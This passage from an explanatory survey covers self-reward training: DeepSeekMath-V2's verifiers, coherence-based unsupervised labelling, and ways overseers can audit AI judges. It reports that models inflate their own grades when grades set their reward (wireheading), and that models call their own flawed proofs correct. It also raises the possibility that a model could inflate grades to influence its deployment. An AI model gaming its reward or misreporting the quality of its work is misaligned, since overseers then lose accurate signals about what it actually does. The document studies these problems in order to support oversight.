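*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how models can take over grading from humans. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and a verifier learned to predict those scores. But a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing a flaw that doesn't exist. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and a meta-verifier learned from these scores to check whether the reported flaws were real.

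When the meta-verifier's verdict became part of the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also assigned those scores, so the increase mainly shows that training raised the reward.

The model that wrote the proofs was a poor judge of them. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment. Apart from a condition on formatting, the reward is

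$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the writer's own score, and *m* is the quality of the writer's analysis. If a proof is worthless (*s* = 0) and the writer claims a perfect score, it earns nothing. If it admits the failure and analyses it well, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so honesty pays, but solving the problem pays more. The writer can't raise its reward just by giving itself a higher grade.

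As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers automated the marking by having the verifier write many independent analyses of each proof and then checking every flaw it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks.

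Repeated checking works only if the verifier sometimes detects the error. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, 64 clean analyses are no better evidence that the flaw is absent than one.

Experts therefore marked the best proofs from three contests. The model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had each passed all 64 verification attempts. This is good evidence that the verifier worked on competition proofs, where mathematicians already agree on what counts as correct.

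These reports show that two leading Chinese developers have used self-grading to train large models, with people setting or checking the standard. They don't show that self-grading caused the models' strong results, or that most other laboratories train the same way.

### The case for a judge that learns

People who can't follow a proof or a long program may reward work that merely looks right. A judge that improves with the policy might be able to check proofs and programs that people can't, but it must also apply the standard that people intended. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* tests how far a model can do this without any labels.

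Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, assumes that pretraining has already taught the model what people mean by words such as "true" and "helpful". Given a set *D* of examples, the method searches for labels that fit together, using the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_{i}\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label *y_i* from all the other labelled examples. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two.

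The researchers illustrate the score with four claims. Two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking its tests, and the other two are the reverse of these. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. If honesty is the more harmless choice, then correct code probably is too, so the labels on those two claims predict each other and the set scores well.

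A set of labels that always prefers lying and hacking is also free of contradictions and follows a pattern. It scores lower only because of the concept of "harmless" that the model has already learned. Using coherence to choose labels therefore depends on that concept being right.

There are far too many possible labellings to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one example at a time. It chooses the most probable label for that example, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on. The final labels serve as training data. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources.

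| Task | Outside labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which chat answer is better? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the chat task, each outside label came from one person, while the test used the majority verdict of four people. The model's own labels therefore predicted a group's preferences better than individual annotators' labels did, but human judgment was still the standard of success.

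The blog task matters most for the argument about oversight because people were bad at it, with five annotators averaging about 60%, well below the model. The researchers could confirm the model's advantage only because the bloggers had stated their gender. When people can neither judge an answer nor look it up, they have no such way to confirm that a model's coherent labels are correct.

The method failed when the researchers chose a preference unrelated to the model's idea of a good poem. They built pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. It did no better than chance. The method also needed the contradiction rule on the chat task, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. The researchers still want people to write the principles that a model should follow and to check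 that it interprets them as intended.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, so more coherent behaviours take fewer bits to encode under the pretrained model. For example, a set of labels with a joint probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, while one with a joint probability of 1/1,024 takes 10.

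A flexible model can fit a few human labels exactly and still generalise badly. Preferring short descriptions limits this problem, and works best when the starting model is close to the process that produced the data. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the closest available match to that process. It calls the full training pipeline semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels. On this account, coherence extends a standard that people supplied rather than replacing it.

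### When the judge and the policy share a mistake

Suppose a model has learned to treat reassuring people as the same thing as helping them. It tells a user not to worry about a symptom that needs a doctor, then gives that answer a high grade. Training makes such answers more common, and nothing in the loop corrects them. Human graders can make the same mistake, but a doctor who reviews their work can correct them. More data won't average out the model's mistake, because it affects many prompts in the same way. Errors from a shared rule similarly misdirected training in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

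Agreement among a model's judgments is also poor evidence of honesty, since a model that always tells people what they want to hear can be perfectly consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges this problem in an earlier method, which searched a model's activations for a feature as consistent as truth should be. Many features other than truth are also that consistent. Requiring labels to predict one another rules out some of them, but labels based on what most people would approve of would also predict one another.

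The TruthfulQA result is encouraging here because the model's labels mostly matched the truth, even though popular misconceptions are also familiar to it. But those labels came from a pretrained model that wasn't rewarded for them, so the result is weaker evidence about a model whose reward depends on its own judgments.

Self-reward also changes the standard from round to round, even if nobody edits the rubric. The first judge might interpret "be concise" as 200 words and the tenth as 50. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. This can happen quickly, as with the meta-judge described earlier, whose preference for high scores grew as it trained.

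Much of the disagreement is about what improves when a judge improves. DeepSeek's verifier got better at finding errors in proofs, where few people would dispute what counts as an error. For advice or creative writing, a judge can get better at applying a slightly wrong standard, which doesn't correct the standard and may make the results more persuasive.

### When the grade is the reward

Wireheading means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tests whether language models do something similar when their own grades determine their reward.

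The theoretical argument assumes that a model can always award itself a 1. If honest work earns at most *r* < 1, then inflating the grade earns at least 1 − *r* more than honest work does. The proof shows that inflation is the best strategy, but not that training will find it.

To find out, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
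|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The true score |
| Honest | Yes | The true score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing news in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same grading prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of tying the grade to the reward.

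On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, but its true score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. It was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade earned no reward. More than half of the inflation in the Selfgrade condition was therefore ordinary overconfidence.

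On film reviews, grade inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near zero or negative in the Honest condition. Mistral got 75% of arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and still inflate its grades.

The absolute figures for summaries probably overstate the problem. The true score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. A good summary in different words can score low, so a grade far above the ROUGE score may be fair. The difference between the Honest and Selfgrade conditions is more reliable, because both used the same measure.

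The models in the experiment could also inflate their grades more directly than most self-reward methods allow. Training reinforced the grade as well as the answer, so a model could get a higher reward just by writing a higher number. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the self-generated training pairs contained only answers. K2 compares answers with one another, so it gains nothing by giving them all top marks. A model that uses the same weights to write and to judge can still become more lenient indirectly.

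Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough in the future. A model that understands its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiments with two small models did not test this possibility.

### What overseers can measure

Overseers can't tell from a rising self-reward whether the judge is still right, so they have to test the judge separately. Yang and colleagues call the judge's correctness "feedback fidelity" and recommend evaluating it alongside the policy's abilities.

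The most direct test compares the judge's verdicts with human labels that training never uses. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which both controlled a robot and judged whether its actions had succeeded. Of 264 actions that people had labelled failures, the model passed only 19, fewer than any other judge tested. A harsh judge would also pass few failures, and GPT-6 Astra's overall accuracy was 79.25%, so most of its errors were of other kinds. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 78.25%, which suggests that the result did not depend on a model judging itself. In the same study, fine-tuning an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on GPT-6 Astra's verdicts halved the number of failed actions it passed, but this doesn't test self-reward because the verdicts came from another model.

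In self-reward training, people would need to label new answers in every round, because the policy's mistakes change, and they should do so without seeing the model's grades. Small samples give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If people find 19 errors in 264 answers, the measured rate is 7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%, so they would miss a small change between rounds. Rare problems are even harder to detect. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Overseers therefore need extra samples from the prompts where a mistake would do the most harm.

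When people can't grade the work themselves, overseers can test the judge on questions whose answers they know by other means, as in the blog experiment. Experts can also check the flaws that a judge reports, which Shao and colleagues found easier than finding flaws from scratch. Checking reported flaws doesn't reveal the ones the judge missed, but overseers could insert known errors into correct work and count how many the judge finds.

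A frozen second judge helps to separate better answers from more generous grading. Overseers can save some answers and a copy of the judge before training, then have both the old and the new judge score both sets of answers. With made-up scores out of 5, the result might look like this:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| New answers | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The training reward appears to have risen by 1.1 points, from 3.5 to 4.6. But the old judge scores the new answers only 0.3 points higher than the old ones. Another 0.6 points come from leniency, since the new judge scores the old answers that much higher than the old judge did. The remaining 0.2 points come from the new judge's bias toward the new answers.

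Even the 0.3 points may not be a real improvement, since a policy can learn to get undeserved high scores from a frozen judge, including one from another model family, as in Zhou's experiment. A frozen judge from another family is still useful because it is less likely to share the policy's biases, but it can't replace human labels.

Overseers can also track how the judge's standard drifts by having each new judge score the same fixed set of answers. The average score shows whether grading has become more generous, and the share of top marks shows whether the scale still has room to separate the best answers. The number of answer pairs whose ranking has reversed is more important, because a reversal changes which answer the model is trained to prefer.

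People need to compare each new judge with the first one as well as with its predecessor. If every round changes 2% of the verdicts and none of them change back, a comparison with the previous judge will never show more than a 2% change, yet after ten rounds 20% of the original verdicts will have changed. The number of changed verdicts doesn't show whether the standard has become better or worse, because a judge that has learned to spot more errors will also disagree with the first judge. To find out, people have to look at the cases where the two judges disagree.
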